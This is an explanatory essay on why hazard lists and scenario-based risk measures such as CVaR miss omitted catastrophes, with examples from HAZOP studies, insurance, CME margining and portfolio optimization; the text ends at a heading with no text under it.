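Some studies look back after an incident to check whether the earlier analysis had predicted it. According to Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, these studies commonly find that teams had identified only half of the important scenarios. Companies usually act on the hazards a team lists, so the accidents that still happen come disproportionately from the hazards the team missed. One half is therefore not a good estimate of the share of a plant's hazards that a typical list contains.

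Suppose a plant has 100 equally dangerous hazards and the team finds and lists 90 of them. Safeguards then cut the accident rate from each listed hazard to a tenth of its original level. The listed hazards will now cause nine accidents for every ten caused by the missed ones. An investigator who looks only at accidents will find that the team had listed the causes of 47% of them, although it had listed 90% of the hazards. The lower figure is still the relevant one for the plant's workers, because the ten missed hazards cause more than half of the remaining accidents.

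MacGregor's *Results Matter* describes a review of 21 US Chemical Safety Board investigations of serious chemical-plant accidents from 1998 to 2008. The accidents killed 39 people and injured 282. The most frequent failing was that the hazard analysis had not identified a credible cause. MacGregor then took the drawings used in HAZOP studies of real oil and gas facilities and analysed them with a different method, which works forward from equipment failures and operator errors. At a heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team had listed 58 distinct causes and the other method produced 93. At a gas well, the numbers were 67 and 119.

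MacGregor promotes the rival method, so these comparisons need some care. They are also ratios of the number of causes listed, so they don't measure the share of hazards found. In one section of the heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP listed 15% more causes than the rival method, and overall it included several that only people who worked at the site could have known about. But it had no entry for a loss of power or a pool of burning fuel, and those gaps are hard to excuse. The team listed nearly as many causes as the rival method in the first section, but only a fifth as many in the last. MacGregor suspects that the team was tired or short of time, though the gas-well study showed no such decline.

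Practitioners disagree about whether to blame the method or the people who use it. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009), the source of the 21 cases, attributes undetected hazards to "continued misapplication" of the techniques. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, says that a good team with accurate drawings will find nearly all of the major accident scenarios. In its experience, scenarios are usually missed because a client did not agree to a separate study of start-up and similar procedures. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) identifies limits in the method as well, including its dependence on the quality of human imagination.

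Someone who reads a finished HAZOP report often can't tell whether the team was experienced and well rested, or whether it skipped the start-up procedure to save a week. So even if the consultancy is right about what HAZOP can do under good conditions, the average performance of HAZOPs in practice is the better guide for that reader.

### Comparing two independent lists

Caseley and colleagues found a way to estimate, before any accident, how many hazards a list omits. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with the same equipment for a military vehicle, and each wrote its own list of hazards. Safety auditors matched the two lists and applied capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations.

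A biologist who tags 20 fish, releases them and later catches 30 fish, of which 15 have tags, concludes that she tagged about half of the population. There are then about 40 fish in the lake. For hazards, let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the lengths of the two lists and *N*₁₂ the number of entries that they share. The estimated total is

*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

Halfway through the assessment, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards for the basic system, with 22 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 67.5. Together they had found 56, so about 11 or 12 hazards were probably on neither list. By the end they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of just under 47. Together they had found 46, and each contractor had listed at least 85% of the estimated total. The hazards that only one contractor had noticed included excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation.

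The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects, so obvious hazards will tend to appear on both lists, making the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate also excludes hazards that nobody in the profession has encountered and no checklist includes, so "about one missing" is best read as about one missing hazard of the sort that such teams can find.

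The auditors also compared the contractors' severity ratings for the 35 shared hazards. The contractors agreed on 23. In two cases, one contractor rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as a design that used more toxic materials, but the comparison suggests that a listed hazard can easily be understated.

### Missing mass

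Capture–recapture estimates the number of missing hazards. It's often more useful to know how frequently they will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, based on an idea from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. It applies to a sample of events that an analyst has sorted into kinds, and it estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared. If the sample contains *n* events, and *N*₁ kinds have appeared exactly once, then

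missing mass ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 incidents, and 30 kinds of incident appear only once. The estimated missing mass is 30/1,000, or 3%, so about three of the next 100 incidents should be of a kind not in the records.

The sample can be used to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet seen. Of the 1,000 incidents, 30 are of a kind that appears only once, so each of them would be new to the other 999. If the incidents happened in random order, the latest was as likely as any other to be one of these 30, so it had about a 3% chance of being something new when it happened. The next incident should have nearly the same chance. If another ten kinds had appeared exactly twice, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.7 percentage points.

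The argument assumes that the recorded incidents are random draws from a stable source. If a faulty batch of valves causes ten leaks in a month, those leaks are not ten separate draws. If the company opens a plant that uses a new process, its old records describe a different source. If staff avoid reporting embarrassing incidents, the estimate applies only to the incidents they are willing to report.

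The formula requires a random sample, so it makes no sense to apply it directly to a scenario list. A list of 40 different hazards contains each of them once, which would give a missing mass of 100%. Even with real incident records, the result depends on how finely the analyst sorts them. An analyst who records "leak from the seal of pump 7" will have many more categories with a single entry than one who records "leak". The defence auditors faced a similar problem when one contractor listed "human error" and the other listed stress, training and manuals separately.

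The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The three new incidents could be a wasp sting, a jammed gate and a burst pipe, or one of them could destroy the plant. A CVaR may average only the worst 1% of cases, so with a missing mass of 3%, omitted scenarios could make up that entire tail.

Another reason the method can't detect very rare catastrophes is that they add so little to the missing mass. If one incident in 10,000 is an explosion, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 incidents will include none. The unseen explosion then adds only 0.01 percentage points to the missing mass, far less than the error in the estimate. A safety manager who sees the missing mass fall steadily from year to year therefore learns almost nothing about explosions.

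### Losses outside the insurers' models

Insurers estimate losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and floods with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible events and the damage to insured property. A loss is "non-modelled" if the model does not cover that kind of event in that place, or leaves out that part of the damage. Insurers can measure some of these losses because they have to pay the claims.

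In the second half of 2011, floods in central Thailand submerged seven industrial estates and stopped factories that made cars, electronics and a large share of the world's hard drives. Estimates of the insured loss run from about $12 billion to $16 billion, of which the Lloyd's market expected to pay roughly $2.2 billion. Insurers generally had no catastrophe model for floods in Thailand, although they had covered flood damage there in ordinary property policies.

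Insurers knew that Thailand flooded, but modellers had concentrated on places where insurers expected larger losses, such as Florida and Japan. Meanwhile manufacturers had been building factories on the Thai flood plain, and the value at risk had grown without attracting the same attention. Models also fell short in Japan that year. Many of the models that insurers used for Japanese earthquakes calculated damage from shaking but not from a tsunami, so they understated the losses from the disaster of March 2011.

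An insurer can use such losses to estimate how much to add to a model's results. If modelled events cost it £800 million over 20 years and everything else cost £200 million, it might add 25% to its modelled losses. This is better than adding nothing, and unlike the Good–Turing estimate, it reflects severity. But if £150 million of the £200 million came from one flood, leaving out that flood would reduce the addition to about 6%. The addition depends heavily on whether a large surprise has already happened, so an insurer is likely to add too little before one and may add too much afterwards.

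### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some catastrophes have no past losses to count. For these, an assessor may have only a scientific argument that the event is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine how much comfort to take from such an argument. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the claim that the argument is sound. A report that calculates a tiny risk has calculated *P*(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that matters is

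*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

Suppose the report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, but its readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The total risk is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the calculation more precise, or reducing the one in a billion to one in a trillion, would barely change the total.

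An argument can be unsound because it omits a scenario. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics. They distinguish it from failures of theory and mistakes in calculation. The probability that an argument is sound is then the probability that its theory is adequate, times the probability that its model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that its calculations are correct.

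Experts' error rates in other fields provide a rough check on whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable chance of a flaw. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. These figures suggest that 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low. However, most errors in papers and prescriptions would not conceal a catastrophe, so an assessor who counts every slip as a flaw should also assume a lower chance of disaster given a flaw.

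That last probability, *P*(*X*|not *A*), is the weakest part of the calculation, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest to estimate. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't show that the thing is dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example falls to about two in a billion, close to the report's figure. The formula shows where the uncertainty lies, but estimating this probability still requires evidence about what would happen if the argument failed.

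They apply it to particle colliders. Before physicists began running one at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies despite natural collisions, but people could only have observed this from a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed the problem. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

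The larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, raised a similar fear about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level the first half of the formula is effectively zero, so all that is left to discuss is how the reasoning could be wrong.

If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, it is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any other probability is higher. With an estimate of 30%, the error could just as well go either way. One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since any argument could be flawed, even one that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible way for the pencil to cause a disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so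 the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the original one in a billion at face value, the estimate still comes to about one in ten million.

A second argument for safety can reduce the risk considerably if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The black-hole analysis for CERN combines two arguments in a somewhat similar way. The first is that any black holes produced there would evaporate, and the second is that even if they did not, the continued existence of certain dense stars rules out the dangerous kinds. Two safety reports that start from the same list of hazards offer much less protection, because an event missing from the list will be missing from both.

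## How CVaR turns a list into one number

Calculating CVaR is simple arithmetic once somebody has listed the possible losses and given each a probability. The calculation uses only the listed losses and their probabilities, so an omitted event has no effect on the result. For the same reason, looking at a smaller and more extreme share of the worst cases, or switching to a stricter risk measure, does not fix the omission.

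### Exact definitions

Write *L* for the uncertain loss and α for the confidence level, which is 95% when the chosen share of worst cases is 5%. VaR is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with a probability of at least α:

VaR = min {*ℓ* : *P*(*L* ≤ *ℓ*) ≥ α}

For the baker at α = 95%, this again gives €20,000. CVaR is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. Here those are the worst five of the hundred years, and the average is again €52,000.

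The definition of CVaR needs more care when the cut-off falls among several equal losses. At α = 96%, CVaR averages the baker's worst four years. Two years cost €70,000 each and three cost €40,000 each, so CVaR counts only two of those three and comes to €55,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, describe this as splitting an "atom" of probability. Two simpler definitions avoid the split by averaging either all losses above VaR (€70,000 here) or all losses at or above it (€52,000). Both can jump when α changes slightly and, unlike CVaR, neither is a coherent risk measure.

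### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

To calculate CVaR from the definition, an analyst has to sort the losses, and the order can change whenever the holdings change. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that needs no sorting:

CVaR = min over η of { η + *E*[(*L* − η)⁺] / (1 − α) }

Here η (eta) is a trial amount of money, which the baker can think of as a reserve. The shortfall, (*L* − η)⁺, is the amount by which the loss exceeds the reserve, or zero if the reserve covers the loss. *E* is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. At α = 95%, dividing by 1 − α multiplies the average shortfall by 20.

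Adding one euro to the reserve raises the first term by one euro and lowers the second by 20 times the probability that the loss exceeds the reserve, so the total falls as long as that probability is above 5%. The reserve that minimizes the total is therefore the VaR. At that reserve, the second term is the average excess over VaR in the worst 5% of cases, and the total is CVaR.

The baker's formula gives €72,000 with no reserve and €70,000 with a reserve of €70,000. Any reserve between €20,000 and €40,000 gives the minimum, €52,000, which matches the average of the worst five years. The lowest of these reserves is the VaR.

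With a finite list, the formula becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve quickly even with thousands of scenarios. Let scenario *k* have probability *p*ₖ and loss *L*ₖ, and give each scenario its own variable *u*ₖ for the shortfall. The program is then to

minimize η + (*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ) / (1 − α)

subject to *u*ₖ ≥ *L*ₖ − η and *u*ₖ ≥ 0 for every *k*

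Because the software is minimizing, it lowers each *u*ₖ until it reaches one of its two limits, at which point *u*ₖ equals the shortfall. If each loss is proportional to the amounts held, the program can choose the holdings at the same time. VaR is much harder to minimize. *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based value-at-risk* explains that minimizing VaR requires integer programming, which becomes more difficult as the number of scenarios grows.

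In *Tail Risk under Unknown Loss Distributions*, Oliveira (2026) applies the method to a shop ordering battery backup kits before a season of power cuts. The shop loses 230 on each unsold kit and 360 on each kit it could have sold but did not have. With 1,000 scenarios for demand, an order of 1,230 kits gives the lowest average loss, about 61,000, but its 90% CVaR is about 214,000. Ordering 1,506 kits cuts the CVaR to about 150,000 and raises the average loss to about 80,000. Each scenario adds one *u* and two constraints, so if no scenario includes a month-long blackout, that possibility adds no constraints and cannot affect the order.

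### Four axioms and a theorem

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure ought to have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses *L* and *M* and a risk measure ρ, they are:

| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If *L* ≤ *M* in every state, ρ(*L*) ≤ ρ(*M*) | A position that never loses more is no riskier |
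| Subadditivity | ρ(*L* + *M*) ≤ ρ(*L*) + ρ(*M*) | Combining two positions creates no extra risk |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(*cL*) = *c*ρ(*L*) for *c* ≥ 0 | Doubling a position doubles its risk |
| Translation invariance | ρ(*L* + *a*) = ρ(*L*) + *a* | A certain extra loss of €10 adds €10 to the risk |

VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose a bank makes two unrelated loans of €100, each with a 4% chance of total loss. The 95% VaR of each loan is zero, because default is less likely than 5%. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, so the VaR of the two together is €100. A bank that relied on VaR could report zero risk by holding the loans in separate subsidiaries. The CVaR is €80 for each loan and about €103 for the pair, which is less than the €160 sum.

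Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, point out that, together with the other axioms, it implies that if a position is acceptable, so is any multiple of it, however large. A trader who can easily sell a hundred barrels of oil may be unable to sell a hundred million without collapsing the price. Föllmer and Weber prefer the wider class of convex risk measures, which still reward diversification but allow risk to grow faster than the position's size.

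Artzner and colleagues also proved that every coherent measure has the same basic form. Take a finite set of *n* states, each a complete description of how things turn out, so that a position is just a list of losses *L*₁ to *L*ₙ. A measure is coherent exactly when there is a set *Q* of probability weightings for which

ρ(*L*) = max over *q* in *Q* of (*q*₁*L*₁ + *q*₂*L*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*L*ₙ)

A weighting gives each state a share *q*ₖ of zero or more, and the shares add up to one. The risk is the largest average loss under any weighting in the set. Artzner and colleagues call each weighting a "generalized scenario" because it can spread weight over several states instead of describing a single course of events.

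A measure of this form is coherent because the average under any one weighting obeys all four axioms, and so does the largest of several averages. For instance, under any weighting, the average of *L* + *M* is at most the largest average of *L* plus the largest average of *M*.

The proof in the other direction uses geometry. A position is acceptable if its risk is zero or less. Under the axioms, adding two acceptable positions or scaling one up gives another acceptable position, so the acceptable positions form a convex cone. This cone is the intersection of half-spaces, each corresponding to a set of weights under which every acceptable position has an average loss of zero or less. Monotonicity prevents the weights from being negative, and translation invariance makes them add up to one.

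For CVaR, Föllmer and Weber describe the set *Q* exactly. If the analyst's own probabilities are *p*ₖ, then *Q* contains every weighting that satisfies

*q*ₖ ≤ *p*ₖ / (1 − α)

At α = 95%, no state can receive more than 20 times its original probability. Each of the baker's hundred years starts with a weight of 1/100, which can rise to at most 1/5. The weighting with the largest average loss puts 1/5 on each of the five worst years and nothing on the other 95.

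### How SPAN sets a deposit

The clearing house of a futures exchange stands between buyers and sellers and bears the loss if one of them cannot pay, so it requires a deposit called margin. In 1988, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) developed a rule for setting margin, the Standard Portfolio Analysis of Risk (SPAN). More than 50 exchanges and clearing organizations have adopted it, according to CME Group's *SPAN Methodology*.

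The version that Artzner and colleagues analysed recalculates the value of a portfolio in 16 scenarios. In 14 of them, volatility (the size of the price swings that traders expect) rises or falls, and the price either stays the same or moves up or down by one third, two thirds or all of a set range. The other two are extreme price moves, one up and one down. The margin is the largest loss in any of the 16, counting only 35% of the loss in the extreme moves.

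Suppose a portfolio of options loses at most $9,000 in the fourteen ordinary scenarios and $30,000 in the extreme rise. SPAN counts 35% of the loss in the extreme rise, which is $10,500, and this becomes the margin. SPAN uses no estimated probabilities, but it still fits the theorem. Each ordinary scenario puts all the weight on one state, while the extreme rise puts 35% on the price jump and 65% on no change. The margin is the largest of 16 average losses, so SPAN is coherent.

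A coherent risk measure can still set the margin too low. If the extreme rise happened, the clearing house would be $19,500 short, even though the event was on its list. Charging the full loss would tie up much more of traders' money, which is presumably why SPAN discounts it. The axioms don't determine how much protection the margin should provide.

CME is gradually replacing SPAN with SPAN 2. CME Group's *Explore Risk Management* dates the move to 2023 for energy products, 2024 for equities, and 2026 for interest rates and currencies, with farm products and other commodities still to come. CME Group's *SPAN 2 Methodology and Functionality* describes the new margin as a weighted mix of a VaR from at least ten years of prices and the losses in stress scenarios, plus charges for positions that are costly to sell or unusually large. The charge for large positions departs from positive homogeneity,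 which is right given Föllmer and Weber's objection. Because it includes VaR, SPAN 2 may also fail subadditivity.

Some of the stress scenarios in SPAN 2 are events that have never happened, which is an improvement on relying on past prices alone. Staff must still think of these events and decide how severe to make them. In August 2026 CME Clearing (2026) decided to make the hypothetical scenarios milder for some groups of products while also changing a floor on volatility. It expected the combined effect on a portfolio's margin to be generally under 10%.

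### Why an omitted event counts for nothing

If an analyst gives a state a probability of zero, CVaR limits its weight to *p*ₖ / (1 − α), which is also zero. The state then adds nothing to the average, whether the loss is a thousand euros or a trillion. CVaR can multiply a state's weight by 20 or 100, but only if the analyst gave it a probability above zero.

Oil prices in April 2020 are a real example. CME's standard option-pricing models, Whaley and Black 76, assume that the price of a futures contract always stays above zero. On 20 April, with storage filling up during the first Covid-19 lockdowns, the contract for May delivery of US crude oil settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. A trader who had bought one contract of 1,000 barrels at $20 could lose at most $20,000 according to the models, but lost $57,630.

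CME Clearing (2020) had foreseen that the price could go negative, and on 8 April it told its members that it had a tested plan for this. CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020), issued on 21 April, announced a move the next day to a model that allows prices below zero. US regulators later reminded exchanges and clearing houses to prepare for possible negative prices, as National Law Review's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory Addressing Current Market Conditions* (2020) reports. Four months after the switch, CME Clearing's *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020) announced a return to the old models, which give negative prices a probability of zero.

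Coherent measures that do not use the analyst's probabilities can avoid this problem. For example, the maximum over all described states includes a state that the analyst considers impossible. But an event that nobody has described has no *L*ₖ, so no choice of weights can include it.

The axioms imply that a position's risk cannot exceed *m*, the worst loss on the list. The position loses at most *m* in every listed scenario, so by monotonicity its risk is no greater than that of a certain loss of *m*. By translation invariance, the risk of a certain loss of *m* is *m*, given that a position with no possible loss has no risk. The argument does not use subadditivity, so it also applies to VaR.

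Artzner and colleagues present their theorem as showing that scenario-based methods can produce any coherent measure. For the same reason, no coherent measure can account for a catastrophe missing from its list of states.

### A hundred losses and one more

Take a list of a hundred equally likely losses of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The worst 1% of cases is the single loss of 100, so the 99% CVaR is 100. Now suppose there is also an unlisted loss of 10,000 with a probability of 0.1%. The hundred listed losses share the remaining 99.9%. The worst 1% of cases now consists of the 0.1% with a loss of 10,000 and another 0.9% with a loss of 100, so the true CVaR is

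(0.001 × 10,000 + 0.009 × 100) / 0.01 = 1,090

The CVaR calculated from the list is too low by a factor of almost 11, although every entry on the list is right to within a thousandth of its probability. The loss of 10,000 would also be easy to omit, since a hundred years of records would probably not include it.

For an extra loss of size *S* and probability *p* of up to 1%, the true 99% CVaR is 100 + 100*p*(*S* − 100). The table gives some values. In every case, the CVaR calculated from the original list is still 100.

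| Probability of the extra loss | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 109 | 199 | 10,099 |
| 0.1% | 190 | 1,090 | 100,090 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The error from omitting an event depends almost entirely on the event's probability multiplied by the size of its loss. Omitting an event that is both rare and fairly mild adds little error, and an assessor who leaves out dozens of these may still have a useful figure. The size of a catastrophe can easily be uncertain by a factor of a hundred, which makes the error in the CVaR uncertain by about as much.

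If the list does include the extra loss, CVaR shows it far better than VaR. The 99% VaR of the original list is 99, and adding any of the nine losses in the table raises it only to 100. A bank that limited its VaR could take on a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million and barely change its reported risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev criticize VaR for this bias toward optimism, since it gives only a lower bound on losses in the worst cases. VaR can also change abruptly. If the probability of the extra loss rises from exactly 1% to slightly more, VaR jumps from 100 to the full size of the loss.

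CVaR's sensitivity makes it hard to estimate. If the probability of the 10,000 loss is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the CVaR rises from 1,090 to 2,080, while VaR stays at 100. Hardly anyone can estimate a probability that small to within a factor of two. Föllmer and Weber note that statisticians would call VaR the more robust of the two, but add that measures such as CVaR are meant to respond to the tail. For a risk of catastrophe, an unstable estimate is surely more useful than one that ignores the event.

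### Why stricter settings do not help

A cautious regulator might raise α so that CVaR concentrates on more extreme cases. If the list still omits the 10,000 loss, which has a probability of 0.1%, raising α makes the error larger.

| α | CVaR from the list | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.5 | 195 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,090 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10,000 |

Once α reaches 99%, the worst entry fills the whole tail, and the CVaR from the list stops rising. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove this for any list whose worst loss has a probability greater than 1 − α. The true CVaR keeps rising because the unlisted loss makes up a growing share of the tail. The regulator who asks for the 99.9% figure therefore gets the same 100 as at 99%, even though the higher level sounds more reassuring.

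Choosing a stricter measure doesn't help either. The strictest one that Föllmer and Weber discuss requires enough capital to cover every loss that has a positive probability, which on the original list is again 100. When data are sparse, Oliveira suggests taking the highest CVaR over several probability models instead of trusting one. This works well if the models disagree about how likely the listed events are, but it can reflect the 10,000 loss only if at least one model includes it. For that to happen, somebody must have thought of the loss, or a model's tail must extend beyond past losses. Some measures instead reserve a share of the weight for events that nobody has described, but someone has to choose both the share and the loss that goes with it.

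Statistical checks on the estimate can also be misleading. Oliveira recommends the bootstrap, in which an analyst draws many new samples from the existing data and recalculates CVaR each time to see how much it varies. For the list of a hundred losses, each sample contains a hundred draws from the list, with repeats allowed, and its 99% CVaR is the largest loss drawn. That loss is between 96 and 100 in more than 99% of the samples. An analyst could honestly report a narrow margin of error around 100 while the true CVaR was 1,090, because every sample came from a list without the 10,000 loss.

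## How an optimizer exploits what the list omits

The baker who used an incomplete list to choose a flour supplier ended up more exposed to contamination, the event the list left out. Searching over many more options can make such an error far larger. The clearest mathematics on this comes from portfolio selection, in which an investor chooses how much of each asset to hold to minimize a risk measure.

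### Two assets and two scenarios

*Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (Kondor and Varga-Haszonits, 2008) starts with the smallest possible case. An investor has two assets and a list of two scenarios, and she wants the portfolio that minimizes her worst loss on the list.

Suppose she has €100. Asset A gains 4% in the first scenario and loses 1% in the second. Asset B gains 2% and loses 3%, so A does better in both. She could put everything into A and lose at most €1 in either scenario. But she can also sell B short, which means borrowing some of B, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. The sale gives her more money to put into A.

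| Held in A | Held in B | Result in scenario 1 | Result in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €0 | +€4 | −€1 |
| €1,000 | −€900 | +€22 | +€17 |
| €10,000 | −€9,900 | +€202 | +€197 |

In the last row the "worst loss" is a gain of €197. A larger position always looks safer than a smaller one, so the measured risk falls without bound and no best portfolio exists.

Suppose a third scenario is possible, in which A loses 1% and B gains 4%. The portfolio in the last row would then lose €496, almost five times what the investor started with. If she had put this scenario on her list, the best portfolio would have been €100 in A with no short position, and she could have lost at most €1. Someone who already held €100 of A and only wanted to measure the risk would have found the same worst loss of €1 with or without the scenario. The omission harmed the investor because she used the list to search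 for the best portfolio.

### Why the measured risk has no floor

The same thing happens with any number of assets and scenarios. Suppose two portfolios *u* and *v* cost the same, and *u* beats *v* by at least *c* > 0 in every listed scenario. Then the position *u* − *v*, which holds *u* and shorts *v*, costs nothing and gains at least *c* in each of those scenarios.

Take any portfolio *w* and add *a* units of *u* − *v*. In every scenario, the loss is now lower by at least *ac*. By monotonicity, the new portfolio is no riskier than *w* with a certain gain of *ac*, and by translation invariance a certain gain of *ac* lowers the risk by exactly that amount. So

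ρ(*w* + *a*(*u* − *v*)) ≤ ρ(*w*) − *ac*

Each unit of *u* − *v* cuts the measured risk by at least *c*, and the investor can add as many units as she likes. This argument uses only two of the four axioms of coherence, so it applies to VaR as well as CVaR. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits use all four in their proof and leave open whether the problem occurs only with coherent measures.

They state their theorem for a weaker kind of dominance, in which *u* is never worse than *v* and is better in at least one scenario. That version does not follow from the axioms alone. Suppose A and B both gain 1% in the first scenario, while A gains 5% and B gains 3% in the second. A dominates B in the weaker sense, but an investor with €100 gains exactly €1 in the first scenario whatever mix of the two she holds, so the measured risk cannot fall below −€1. If returns are drawn from a continuous distribution, such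 ties have probability zero, so the gap in the proof does not affect the probabilities given below.

The theorem matters most for catastrophes when *u* is a strategy that earns a little money in ordinary times and loses a great deal in a disaster, such as selling earthquake insurance. If no scenario on the list contains an earthquake, an investor who sells the insurance collects the premium and pays no claims in every listed scenario. Selling beats holding cash by the premium in each one, so the theorem applies with *c* equal to the premium, and the portfolio with the lowest measured risk is the one with the most insurance sold. An optimizer that minimizes measured risk will choose that portfolio even if the investor doesn't know that the list omits earthquakes.

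A risk measure that behaves like this is working as its designers intended. If *u* really did beat *v* in every possible state of the world, *u* − *v* would always make money, and buying more of it would carry no risk. But a measure calculated from a list gives the same result when *u* beats *v* only in the listed scenarios and loses in one that the list omits.

### How often chance alone is enough

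Nobody has to leave anything out deliberately. When the scenarios are a random sample, such as the last few years of market returns, one combination of assets may beat another throughout the sample by luck. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits give the probability that the worst-loss problem has a solution with *N* assets and *T* random scenarios, where *T* is at least *N*:

*p*(*N*, *T*) = [C(*T*−1, *N*−1) + C(*T*−1, *N*) + … + C(*T*−1, *T*−1)] / 2ᵀ⁻¹

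C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The formula holds for elliptical distributions, which include the normal distribution. Its value equals the probability of getting at least *N* − 1 heads in *T* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With two assets and two scenarios, this is the probability of getting a head in one toss, so half of all samples have no solution.

For ten assets, the formula gives these figures:

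| Random scenarios | Samples with no solution |
|---|---|
| 15 | 79% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 30 | 1.2% |
| 40 | 0.015% |

The number of assets matters as much as the number of scenarios. Each extra asset gives the investor more combinations to try, and some will do well throughout the sample for no lasting reason. For large portfolios, the optimization problem almost always has a solution when the sample contains more than two scenarios per asset, and almost never does when it contains fewer.

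Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard found in *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* that CVaR at the usual levels has nearly the same threshold. An investor with five years of monthly returns has 60 scenarios, so could expect a solution for up to about 30 assets. Even then the solution might be poor, since the estimation error grows without limit as the portfolio approaches the threshold.

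Fitting a smooth distribution to the sample, instead of using the raw returns, does not necessarily solve the problem. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, fitted a normal distribution to simulated returns that really were normal, and failures became rarer but still occurred.

Adding scenarios quickly makes this kind of failure rarer, provided that they come from a source that can produce the missing event. Going from 20 random scenarios to 40 makes failures about 2,000 times rarer. But if the insurance seller added a million scenarios from a model without earthquakes, selling insurance would still beat holding cash in all of them.

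### What position limits do

Lenders, brokers and regulators limit how much real investors can sell short. If the investor in the two-asset example is not allowed to sell short at all, she puts her €100 into A and the problem has a solution. A limit on short selling keeps positions finite and caps the real loss.

The limit does not give her a better reason for choosing A. If B happens to do better in the next two scenarios, she will move everything into B. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits say that limits only mask the instability, because the solution still jumps from one limit to another as the sample changes. They think limits are in one way worse than no limits, since anyone would notice an infinite position but a portfolio at its limits may look normal. Ciliberti and colleagues also expect holdings to swing widely under a ban on short selling, with many stuck at their limits.

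When the list omits a whole kind of event, the result no longer swings from one calculation to the next. If an investor may put at most 20% of her money at risk by selling earthquake insurance, and her list contains no earthquakes, the calculation will give exactly 20% every time she repeats it, and the result will look reassuringly stable.

Limits are still more useful than this suggests, because a rule that no more than 20% of the money may depend on any one strategy works even if nobody has thought of the event that ruins that strategy. Few other protections do this. But the rule restrains good strategies as much as bad ones. Someone also has to recognize which holdings depend on the same thing, and an unlisted event may connect holdings that appeared unrelated.

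### Fifty months of returns

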